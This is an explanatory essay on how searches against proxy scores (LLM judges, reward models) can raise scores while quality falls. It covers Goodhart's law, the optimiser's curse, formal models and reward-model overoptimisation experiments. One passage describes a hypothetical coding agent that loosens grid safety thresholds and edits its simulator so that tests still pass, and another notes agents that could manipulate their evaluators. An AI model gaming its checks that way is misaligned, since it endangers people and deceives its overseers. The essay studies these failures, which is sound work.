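# Optimising against a proxy evaluation without knowing how the system fails

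## The argument and the terms it uses

Engineers improve many AI systems by automated search. A program changes the system, scores the result, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats, perhaps thousands of times. The search may adjust the numbers inside a model (training), choose among several answers a model has drafted (selection), rewrite the instructions a model receives (prompt optimisation), or have an AI agent edit program code. Somebody has to decide how to score the system before the search begins. If they decide without having looked at how the system fails, the search may raise the score while making the system worse.

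### A support bot and its score

In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs a chatbot. A language model writes its replies to customers, following a page of instructions called the prompt. One instruction is to pass the conversation to a member of staff when a customer disputes a charge, reports an injury or has already asked twice. To improve the replies, the shop scores them. A second language model, known as an LLM judge, marks each reply out of ten for politeness, and the shop deducts one point for every fifty words. A tool then repeatedly rewrites the prompt, runs each version on the same hundred stored conversations, and keeps any rewrite that raises the average score.

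Ninety of those conversations are easy and ten are hard. When the bot hands over a hard one, it uses a hundred words to apologise, ask for the order number and explain that there will be a wait. The judge marks replies down for mentioning a wait and gives this one seven, which falls to five after the deduction. A fifty-word reply that thanks the customer warmly and links to the returns page gets nine from the judge and scores eight after the deduction. A rewrite that drops the handover line therefore gains three points on each of the ten hard conversations, or 0.3 on the average of all hundred, and the tool keeps it even though nobody asked for fewer handovers. A customer who has paid twice for one sofa now gets a short, friendly message but no refund.

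The shop wants customers to get their problems solved, by the bot or by a person. This is the *intended goal*, whether or not anyone has written it down. The handover line stated part of it, but that line was in the only document the tool was allowed to edit. The *proxy evaluation* is the measurable score that stands in for the goal. Here it is the judge's mark minus the deduction for length. In other cases it may be a test suite, a benchmark or a learned reward.

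A *specification gap* is any difference between what the proxy evaluation rewards and what the intended goal requires. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares several kinds of search on language models, counts two sorts of error in a score: requirements it leaves out and requirements it measures wrongly. The shop's score has both, since it gives no credit for a handover and its judge marks an honest warning about a wait as poor manners. The missing credit for handovers would have been easy to add if the shop had thought of escalations or read about them. Anthropic's engineering guidance gives refunds, cancellations and escalations as examples of what a customer-support evaluation might test.

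*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search selects for a higher score, measured for example by the number of candidates it tries or by how far the system has moved from where it started. The tool might never have produced a prompt without the handover line in three rewrites, but it very probably would have in three thousand. An *account of failures* is a written description of how the system goes wrong, how often and how badly, based on examining its behaviour. The shop had no such account, but an afternoon spent reading traces, the full records of individual conversations, would have shown that one conversation in ten was hard and that most of those ended well only because a person took over.

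Economists met a related problem fifty years ago. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to pick the count that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The bank lists his paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the line as a joke and based it on limited observation, not deeper analysis. The wording most people know, "When a measure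 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern’s *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which was about audit in British universities. Banks and universities have incentives, and a prompt optimiser has none in that sense, so only the statistical half of the law carries over. A score that tracked quality among ordinary versions of a system may stop tracking it among versions that a search has picked for their scores. The law implies only that the measure stops being informative, not that anything gets worse.

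### The argument as its proponents put it

In *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?* (July 2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers how to evaluate AI products, apply this worry to prompt optimisers. They say that such tools typically optimise a metric that somebody defined beforehand. A tool can improve a prompt's handling of known failures, "but it cannot discover new ones". They add that writing a prompt by hand forces the writer to work out what the product should do. They also argue that people's standards shift once they have read some outputs (researchers call this criteria drift), so a team cannot fix its metric once and hand it to an optimiser.

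They write that prompt optimisation can be effective "for that last mile of performance" once a team has a high-quality set of evaluations. Their advice is mostly to understand how the system fails before automating the optimisation. The shop, for example, could add a check on handovers and then use its tool to polish the wording.

Husain and Shankar both earn money from teaching what they recommend. Willison notes in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that their course is paid, and *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) mentions more than fifty companies they have helped. Their collected guide, *AI Evals*, says they have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. It includes a discount code for the course and a warning that its contents are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". None of this makes the argument wrong, but the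 argument needs support beyond their confidence. The original piece is a few paragraphs long and reports no experiment in which a team tried both approaches.

Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises, some of which Husain and Shankar leave implicit:

1. An evaluation covers the failures that its author knew of when writing it.
2. A search moves behaviour towards whatever scores well, and so towards whatever the evaluation misjudges in the system's favour.
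3. A failure that the evaluation omits costs the search nothing, and sometimes earns a reward.
4. Finding the omitted failures requires examining what the system does.

If all four hold, a search on a system that nobody has studied can raise the score while the system gets worse, and the score will not show the decline. Nothing in the list makes this result certain, or even likely in a given case.

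### How well the premises hold

The idea that an evaluation covers only known failures rests on how hard it is to predict a language model's errors. Engineers can often predict how ordinary software will fail, but a language model can go wrong in too many ways to list in advance. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, therefore advise teams to write evaluators for errors they have discovered rather than errors they imagine. They allow an exception for a rule that is clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

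A larger exception is a measure of end results, which can detect failures that its author never imagined. Suppose the shop had scored each conversation by whether the customer wrote in again about the same order within a week. That score would have dropped when the handovers stopped, even if nobody at the shop had ever thought about handovers. Such a measure doesn't suit a fast search, because the tool replays stored conversations and no real customer is there to write in again a week later. *AI Evals* recommends measures of this kind, such as the rate at which customers leave, but for following a product over longer periods. So the premise is close to true of rubrics and checklists, which prompt optimisers are usually given, and much less true of outcome measures.

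A search can find the flaws in a score without looking for them. Wahi explains that keeping the outputs with high scores is enough, because a reply that the judge overrates may be rare in the original system, but each round of selection makes replies like it more common. *AI Evals* mentions that tuning a prompt can take hundreds or thousands of evaluations, and each new candidate is another chance to find something that the judge overrates.

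However, a flawed score need not mislead the search. If the shop's judge gave every reply one point too many, the ranking would still be correct, and the tool would reach the same result as with correct scores. (Wahi uses the same case, a constant added to the true reward.) Harm depends on where the errors lie, whether the search can reach them, and whether they favour bad behaviour. A search also moves towards good behaviour that the evaluation scores correctly, which is why people use searches.

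The third premise does not distinguish failures that leave the score unchanged from failures that raise it. Imagine that the shop scored only politeness, and that the judge found handover messages exactly as polite as other replies. Deleting the handover line would then have no effect on the score. The line might survive a thousand rewrites, or it might disappear in the tenth as a side effect of another edit. With the deduction for length, handovers lose points, so the search consistently favours removing them. More optimisation pressure makes the loss of the line more likely in both situations, but in the second the loss also raises the score every time. The most worrying failures are therefore losses of qualities that trade off against something in the score, as thoroughness does against brevity.

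The remaining premise, about examining behaviour, is slightly too strong if one takes "cannot discover" literally. A search can repair an unknown failure by luck. For example, one of the shop's rewrites might stop the bot from quoting an old delivery price even though nobody had noticed the mistake. But only the score feeds back into the search, so nothing would record the repair, and a later rewrite could undo it unnoticed. To learn about a failure that the score doesn't measure, someone or something has to look at what the system did. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that escalates refunds to a human as company policy requires. A reviewer may realise only after reading a few conversations that the process itself frustrates customers, because a check for compliance with the policy would have passed every conversation. Reading a sample of outputs and sorting the problems into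 named kinds of failure is called error analysis, and Husain and Shankar want teams to do it before using any optimiser.

### Three ways a search can turn out

People who report that a search "gamed" its score may mean different things. The support bot example illustrates the differences. Suppose that before the search, the bot and the staff together solved 80 of the 90 easy problems and 9 of the 10 hard ones. The score is higher in every later row of the table.

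| | Easy problems solved (of 90) | Hard problems solved (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Score rises, nothing else changes | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Better where measured, worse elsewhere | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Worse overall | 82 | 1 | 83 |

When the score rises and nothing else changes, the tool has found greetings that the judge scores highly, but customers fare no better or worse than before. The result is wasted effort and a false belief that the product has improved. Wahi cites a production case in which a rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. This is good evidence that a score can rise without quality improving, but it is not evidence that search does damage.

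The mixed result is harder to interpret. Short, friendly replies help people with easy questions, some of whom used to give up halfway through the long replies, and the number of solved problems rises from 89 to 92. Whether the shop is better off depends on how much each failure harms it. Before the search, it left ten easy problems and one hard one unsolved, and afterwards it leaves two easy and six hard. If an unsolved hard problem does the shop more than 1.6 times as much harm as an unsolved easy one, the change has left the shop worse off, and failing a customer with a disputed charge or an injury surely does more harm than that. The same figures then belong in the bottom row. An account of failures therefore has to cover how badly the system fails as well as how often, because without those weights nobody can tell whether a mixed result is a trade-off or a loss.

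Calling a system worse overall requires a baseline for comparison. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls, but an overoptimised system can still be better than the original. In Wahi's toy calculation with five possible outputs, true quality rises from about 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as one search method optimises harder, so the system is overoptimised but still better than it was at the start. With a second method, which draws many outputs and returns the one with the highest score, true quality falls towards 0.10 under the same flawed score. Stopping early would have helped in both cases, but the engineers would have done better not to search at all only in the second.

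### A weak claim and a strong one

The same argument is used to support two claims. The weak claim is that a search goes better when somebody has studied how the system fails and has built the score accordingly. The strong claim is that a person must supply an account of those failures before the search starts.

The four premises support only the weak claim. They require that behaviour be examined, but not by a person or at any particular time. A language model might read the traces. Or a member of the shop's staff might read a sample after the first hundred rewrites, notice that the handovers have stopped, restore an earlier prompt and add a check. That would probably be enough for a prompt that is still being tested. If each rewrite goes straight to live customers, some of them will have lost money before anyone looks, so the case for an early account is stronger.

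The step from the weak claim about *who* to the strong one requires a further premise, that part of the intended goal exists only in people's heads. Husain and Shankar hold something close to this. They write in *AI Evals* that a language model "cannot read your mind", and that people themselves need to watch a system at work before they can say what they want from it. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), an entry in the same guide, gives an example of their worry about delegation, in which a model sorts users' complaints about "lag" under a general heading for performance and the team never learns that slow replies are a recurring grievance. They would have a person annotate at least thirty traces unaided, because early suggestions from an agent can bias the reader, and only then let an agent search the rest for similar cases. So even their version leaves much of the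 labour to machines, while reserving the first reading and the final say for people.

Husain has since supplied some evidence against the strong claim. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a trial of Anthropic's software for building evaluations, using conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool proposed several possible failures and asked the reviewers to choose one before they had read anything. Husain disliked this order of work, and the reviewers could not yet judge whether the failure the tool recommended was real or worth an evaluator. Yet the tool also found real problems by itself, including problems with handoffs to a human, and Husain had not seen a one-shot approach perform better. A model had therefore found the sort of failure that the furniture shop missed. One trial of one tool is thin evidence, but it makes the strong claim look weaker about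 finding failures than about deciding which of them matter.

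## What mathematical models show about when optimisation does harm

In simple cases, mathematical models can show how often a search on an imperfect score ends badly and how much optimisation it takes before it does, because whoever builds the model sets the true quality of every candidate. The four premises do not settle either question.

### Errors that are only noise

Even an unbiased score can show a gain that isn't real. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a prompt on 50 cases each, and every version would pass 70% of cases in the long run. Luck alone will spread the results with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the luckiest version will pass about 85%. The team will see a gain of 15 points, but on 50 fresh cases that version will probably pass close to 70%.

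*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. The overestimate grows with optimisation pressure. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that when all the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by about two with thirty. More testing shrinks the overestimate, and if the team had used 500 cases per version, the luckiest version would have scored about 75%.

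A disappointing winner can still be the right choice. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to ‘The Optimizer's Curse’* (2007), which repairs an error in their simulation, covers three options whose true values differ. When the values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a blind pick, though the winner still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. (The original paper had put the shortfall at 0.22.)

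Their remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate before believing it. If true quality varies among the candidates with variance *a*, the noise has variance *b*, and both follow bell curves, then only the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of a candidate's lead over the average is real. Suppose the true pass rates of the 100 prompts varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then *a* is 9 and *b* is about 42, so a prompt that scores 85% keeps about 18% of its fifteen-point lead. Its true pass rate is probably a little under 73%, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than the score suggested.

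Noise in test scores can lead a tool to replace the version in use with a worse one. Suppose the current prompt has a true pass rate of 75% and each of 100 rewrites has a true pass rate of 70%. The luckiest rewrite still scores about 85%, so the tool adopts it and the system's true pass rate falls by five percentage points. A retest on enough fresh cases would catch the mistake, unless the team keeps choosing winners by the same retest, which would again favour lucky candidates.

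### One bad output in 200

Enough testing averages out random errors but not systematic ones, because the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the true quality of a system's ordinary outputs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator scores these outputs correctly. One output in 200 is instead worthless, but the evaluator gives it the top score of 1.

Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that none of the *n* is bad is 0.995^*n*. In that case the winner is the best of *n* ordinary outputs, and its quality averages *n*/(*n* + 1). If even one is bad, it wins and the true quality is zero. So the expected true quality is

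0.995^*n* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody adds one test that recognises the bad output and gives it zero.

| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Average score | True quality | True quality with the extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
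| 138 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

True quality peaks at 0.87 when *n* = 14. Beyond that, choosing among ordinary outputs adds little more, while the chance of drawing a bad one keeps growing. True quality falls to just below its starting value at *n* = 138 and is close to zero at *n* = 1,000, even though the average score rises throughout. With the extra test, true quality no longer declines.

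More generally, if the bad output turns up with probability *p*, true quality peaks at about *n* = 1/√*p* and drops below its starting level at about *n* = 0.69/*p*. Even an incomplete account of failures lets the search run much longer before it does harm. If the extra test catches nine bad outputs in ten, one output in 2,000 is still bad and undetected. The peak then moves out to about *n* = 44, with a quality of 0.96, and quality doesn't fall below its starting level until nearly 1,400 draws.

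Finding the fault beforehand is harder than fixing it. The score looks excellent on ordinary outputs, where its correlation with true quality is 0.97. Someone who reads thirty of these outputs, the minimum Husain and Shankar recommend for a first unaided reading, has a 14% chance of seeing a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 outputs. But half of the outputs that best-of-138 selection returns are bad, so a reader would very probably notice within five. A search concentrates the faults it exploits, which makes its winners a good place to look for them. This counts against the strong claim about timing, because a careful reading before the search would probably have missed the one fault that mattered.

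### The variants of Goodhart's law

The noisy prompts and the bad output are both cases of Goodhart's law, but more test cases would fix only the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and the noisy prompts illustrate the one they call *regressional*. Choosing by an inexact measure means choosing partly for its errors, which they regard as unavoidable. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets players whose ability is, on average, less exceptional than their height (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

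In the *extremal* variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Sometimes this happens because somebody fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a relationship that bends further out. Sometimes it happens because conditions change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design range. The one-in-200 example is extremal because the score is accurate everywhere except at the very top.

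*Causal* failures come from optimising a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental paper, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. A cruder example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without improving what the pupils learn.

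The remaining variant, *adversarial*, requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A prompt optimiser has no goals of its own, but an AI agent that can work out how its evaluator operates might behave as if it did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excludes this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate their evaluator deliberately, and it warns that its curves may not hold for models that can.

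### Large errors and where they fall

These categories describe mechanisms but not how much harm to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) addresses the amount of harm by writing the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the scoring error. It then examines how *G* changes among candidates with increasingly high *M*.

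The effect of optimisation depends heavily on the tails of the distributions of scoring error and true quality, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has light tails, and nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, whereas wealth has heavy tails, and a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. If scoring errors are distributed like wealth and true quality like height, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to an error.

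Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four regimes.

| Regime | True quality as the search pushes harder | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality, independent light-tailed errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, while the correlation with the score fades among top candidates | Bell curves for both, with quality varying more than the errors |
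| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed quality, independent heavy-tailed errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest on the worst candidates |

The benign regime is the limiting case of the optimiser's curse. With independent errors, the real part of an extreme score is again the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the top candidate is worse than its score suggests, but quality still rises with the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and quality weakens extremely slowly. If the errors are a quarter as large as the differences in quality, their formula implies that the score remains a useful guide down to roughly the top 1 in 3,000 candidates.

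Optimisation does more harm when errors have heavier tails. If true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the independent errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, then as selection gets stricter, the quality of the selected candidates first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average before any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect because score and quality become negatively correlated during the fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where quality falls to its minimum, so they class this case as weak in their table.

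If a candidate's error has nothing to do with its quality, a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. The candidates that reach it are therefore, on average, no worse than the pool they came from. Independent errors can stop a search from improving quality, or undo its gains, but they can't push quality below that of a random pick. That happens only if the errors favour bad candidates, as they do in the one-in-200 example and at the furniture shop, where the judge overrated the replies that left customers without a refund.

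When errors depend on quality, the thickness of the error's tail is a poor guide to how much harm optimisation does. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where low-quality candidates tend to have large errors. Doubling the score a candidate must reach cuts expected quality to a quarter when the error's tail is fairly heavy (a power law with shape 3) and to a sixteenth when it is lighter (shape 5). Lighter tails therefore make quality fall faster, the reverse of what happens when errors are independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where expected quality falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

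Even when quality and error both follow bell curves, optimisation can reduce quality if the two are negatively correlated strongly enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the real fraction of an extreme score is (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of quality, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. They assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the numerator positive. Without that assumption the numerator can be negative, and then quality falls from the first step of the search. This kind of score is easy to detect because it already ranks ordinary outputs the wrong way round on average.

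A high correlation between score and goal, by contrast, is only weak evidence that optimisation is safe. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective a search should be. With a correlation of 0.9, the search should keep at least the top 49% of candidates, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious. In the one-in-200 example, it would limit selection to about the top quarter, or best of four, although quality keeps improving up to best of 14.

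El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a content recommender that adapts to its user. The proxy measure underestimates how hooked the user will become on whatever the recommender has already shown, but its correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored best on the measure produced a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available produced 56,539. They do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the algorithm with the highest score can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with true satisfaction.

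Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on this mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that nobody can write down the true goal in full, so nobody can know the tail of the error or tell in advance which regime applies. They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far anyone optimises it. They seem right about what can be known in advance, but none of the theorems supports their judgement about the default. Even if nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, somebody may still be able to notice it during a search by inspecting the candidates with the highest scores.

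### Qualities that the score leaves out

So far the score has measured the right thing with errors, but a score may also leave out some of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about, such as the revenue, quality and variety of a video feed. The person always wants more of each, but resources are limited. A machine maximises a score that covers only some of these attributes.

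If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources on a scored attribute to raise its score.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, total value is 16. Optimising the score at first raises total value, because the system has plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue, and total value reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. Further optimisation lowers it. If diversity and well-being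 can't go below zero, they end there, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and total value is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The main theorem generalises the final loss. Under its conditions, optimisation on any incomplete score eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

- Every attribute uses up resources, so a gain in one eventually requires a loss in another.
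- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute are one way to arrive at this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The machine optimises the score all the way.

The result may not hold where one of its assumptions fails. Spelling a customer's name correctly takes a support bot almost no effort, so a search would gain little by sacrificing it, even if the score ignores it. In the worked example, total value can't fall below 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Real searches also stop early, whereas the theorem describes the eventual outcome and doesn't specify when value starts to fall. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper first appeared, records a concern about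 how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Still, the assumption about competing resources fits many products quite well. The furniture shop's bot, for example, has a limited number of words, and the score penalises it for using them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can prevent the loss. If the machine has to leave the omitted attributes as they are, every gain in the score is a real gain. Alternatively, a person can keep replacing the score, each time rewarding whatever is most valuable to increase at that moment. In the worked example, rewarding revenue and engagement is correct only until all four attributes reach 5. The second method is guaranteed to work only if the machine moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't destroy resources for no gain. In this model, the person doesn't need a full list of failures before the start, but does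 have to see the state of every attribute throughout, including those outside the current score.

### Limits on how far a search may go

Engineers often limit how far a search may move the system from where it began. A common measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how different one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a bound Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. The bound is 1.7 for *n* = 14, 3.9 for *n* = 138 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even very aggressive selection stays fairly close to the original system by this measure.

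Staying close to the original system doesn't make optimisation safe. In the one-in-200 example at *n* = 1,000, the bound of 5.9 applies with or without the extra test, but true quality is 1.00 with the test and 0.01 without it. A KL limit does cap the damage, but loosely. Wahi derives that if scoring errors lie within a range of width *M*, a system at distance *d* can widen the gap between score and quality by at most *M*√(*d*/2). At *n* = 14 this cap is 0.92, but the gap widens by only 0.06. From *n* = 20 the cap is above 1, which is larger than any possible gap, so it rules nothing out.

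Wahi uses a small example to show that moving a system further does not always do more harm. The system has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, but the evaluator wrongly gives the second one full marks. One method moves the system a long way (a KL divergence of 0.28) towards the first output, which reduces the average overestimate. Another barely moves it (0.013), but towards the second output, and the average overestimate grows from 0.33 to 0.40.

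The same holds for the choice of method. In the five-output calculation, Wahi compares simple stand-ins for training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The stand-in for rewriting the prompt is a single dial with a limited range, which real prompts may not resemble. When the overrated outputs are rare, the dial is the safest of the three, and true quality ends at 0.60, well above the other two. Wahi then changes the score so that it overrates the system's most common output, which is worthless. Training and selection now do harm as they favour that output, and the dial lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. A restricted method therefore protects against overrated outputs that are rare, but not against one the system already produces often.

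Some errors in a proxy score do no harm, however far it is optimised. Best-of-*n* selection picks the same output if a constant is added to every score, or if the scores are distorted in any other way that leaves the outputs in the same order. When an imperfect score is optimised, true quality may rise and then fall, but it may also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi cites.

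Even a poor score can be worth optimising if the search is gentle enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this Goldilocks' Law in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare a search with a baseline that has no information about the goal or the environment, such as an untrained network. They prove that for any limit on how much information a score carries about the true goal, however low, some score within that limit and some level of optimisation pressure will beat the baseline on average. The only condition is that options which look equally good at the start are sometimes not equally good. The result shows only that a suitable score and pressure exist, not how to find them, and it doesn't cover every bad score.

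In the rest of their paper, however, they argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed score for outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless the score carries an impractical amount of information. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other or, in an extended version, nothing about outcomes outside its own group. Real scores at least sometimes generalise better than the proof assumes.

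Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many failures to list. In the one-in-200 example, a single test was enough because there was only one fault. The mathematics does not guarantee that a real system has only one, or that the next will be as rare.

### Two systems with the same scores

In a hypothetical second system, the one-in-200 outputs deserve their top marks because their true quality is 1. The average score is the same in both systems for every value of *n*, but at *n* = 100 true quality is 0.99 in the second system and 0.60 in the flawed one. The right policy is to take as many draws as the budget allows in the second system, but to stop at about 14 draws or add a test in the flawed one.

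The team could distinguish the two cases by reading one of the top-scoring outputs. Analysing the scores can't do this, however many the team collects, because whether the search helps depends on where the errors lie, and the scores contain no information about that.

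## Controlled experiments with learned reward models

A team optimising a real system usually sees only the score, which goes up. To find out whether quality also goes up, someone has to measure it separately at many stages of the search. If quality means what people prefer, this takes a very large number of human judgements, because the differences between stages are small. Researchers have therefore mostly used another model in place of human judges.

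### A model in place of human judges

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses. They then train a reward model on those choices, which scores a response by predicting how much a person would like it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three researchers at OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

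The search did not use the gold model, but the researchers could use it to score as many responses as they wanted at every stage. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, so anyone who saw only the proxy score would have thought the run was a success.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten draws, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored a muddled answer about a tornado highest, giving it 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado answer −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Among 30,000 draws, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model thus rated a pothole above the riddle's standard answer, so its score is the truth only because the experiment defines it that way.

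### How the gold score rises and falls

The OpenAI researchers found a simple formula for each method. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning it is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The coefficient *α* describes the initial gain, and *β* describes the effect that eventually reverses it. Both coefficients differ between methods. The logarithm is natural.

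Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 for best-of-*n* selection. The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, which reaches zero at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 148 draws, and the gain is *α*²/(4*β*) = 1.

| Outputs drawn (*n*) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
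| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In best-of-*n* selection, ten draws bring most of the benefit, and a team that uses seven times as many draws as the peak requires loses only 5% of that benefit. Overshooting is a greater risk in reinforcement learning, where the peak lies at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. In best-of-*n* selection, each further unit of *d* takes many times more draws than the last.

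The formulas were fitted to the data rather than derived from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it makes the curve infinitely steep. But the researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies made *β* smaller. In the worked example, halving *β* would double the best attainable gain and move the peak from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Using 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference.

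Increasing the size of the model under optimisation from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which its gold score peaked, or the gap between proxy and gold scores at that point. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The OpenAI researchers found no equally tidy rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the quality of each possible response follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two things limit the gain. A model at KL divergence *K* from the start can gain at most *σ*√(2*K*) on average, however good its information. And *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, so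 the data can't point to anything better than the best of those. Together,

average gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

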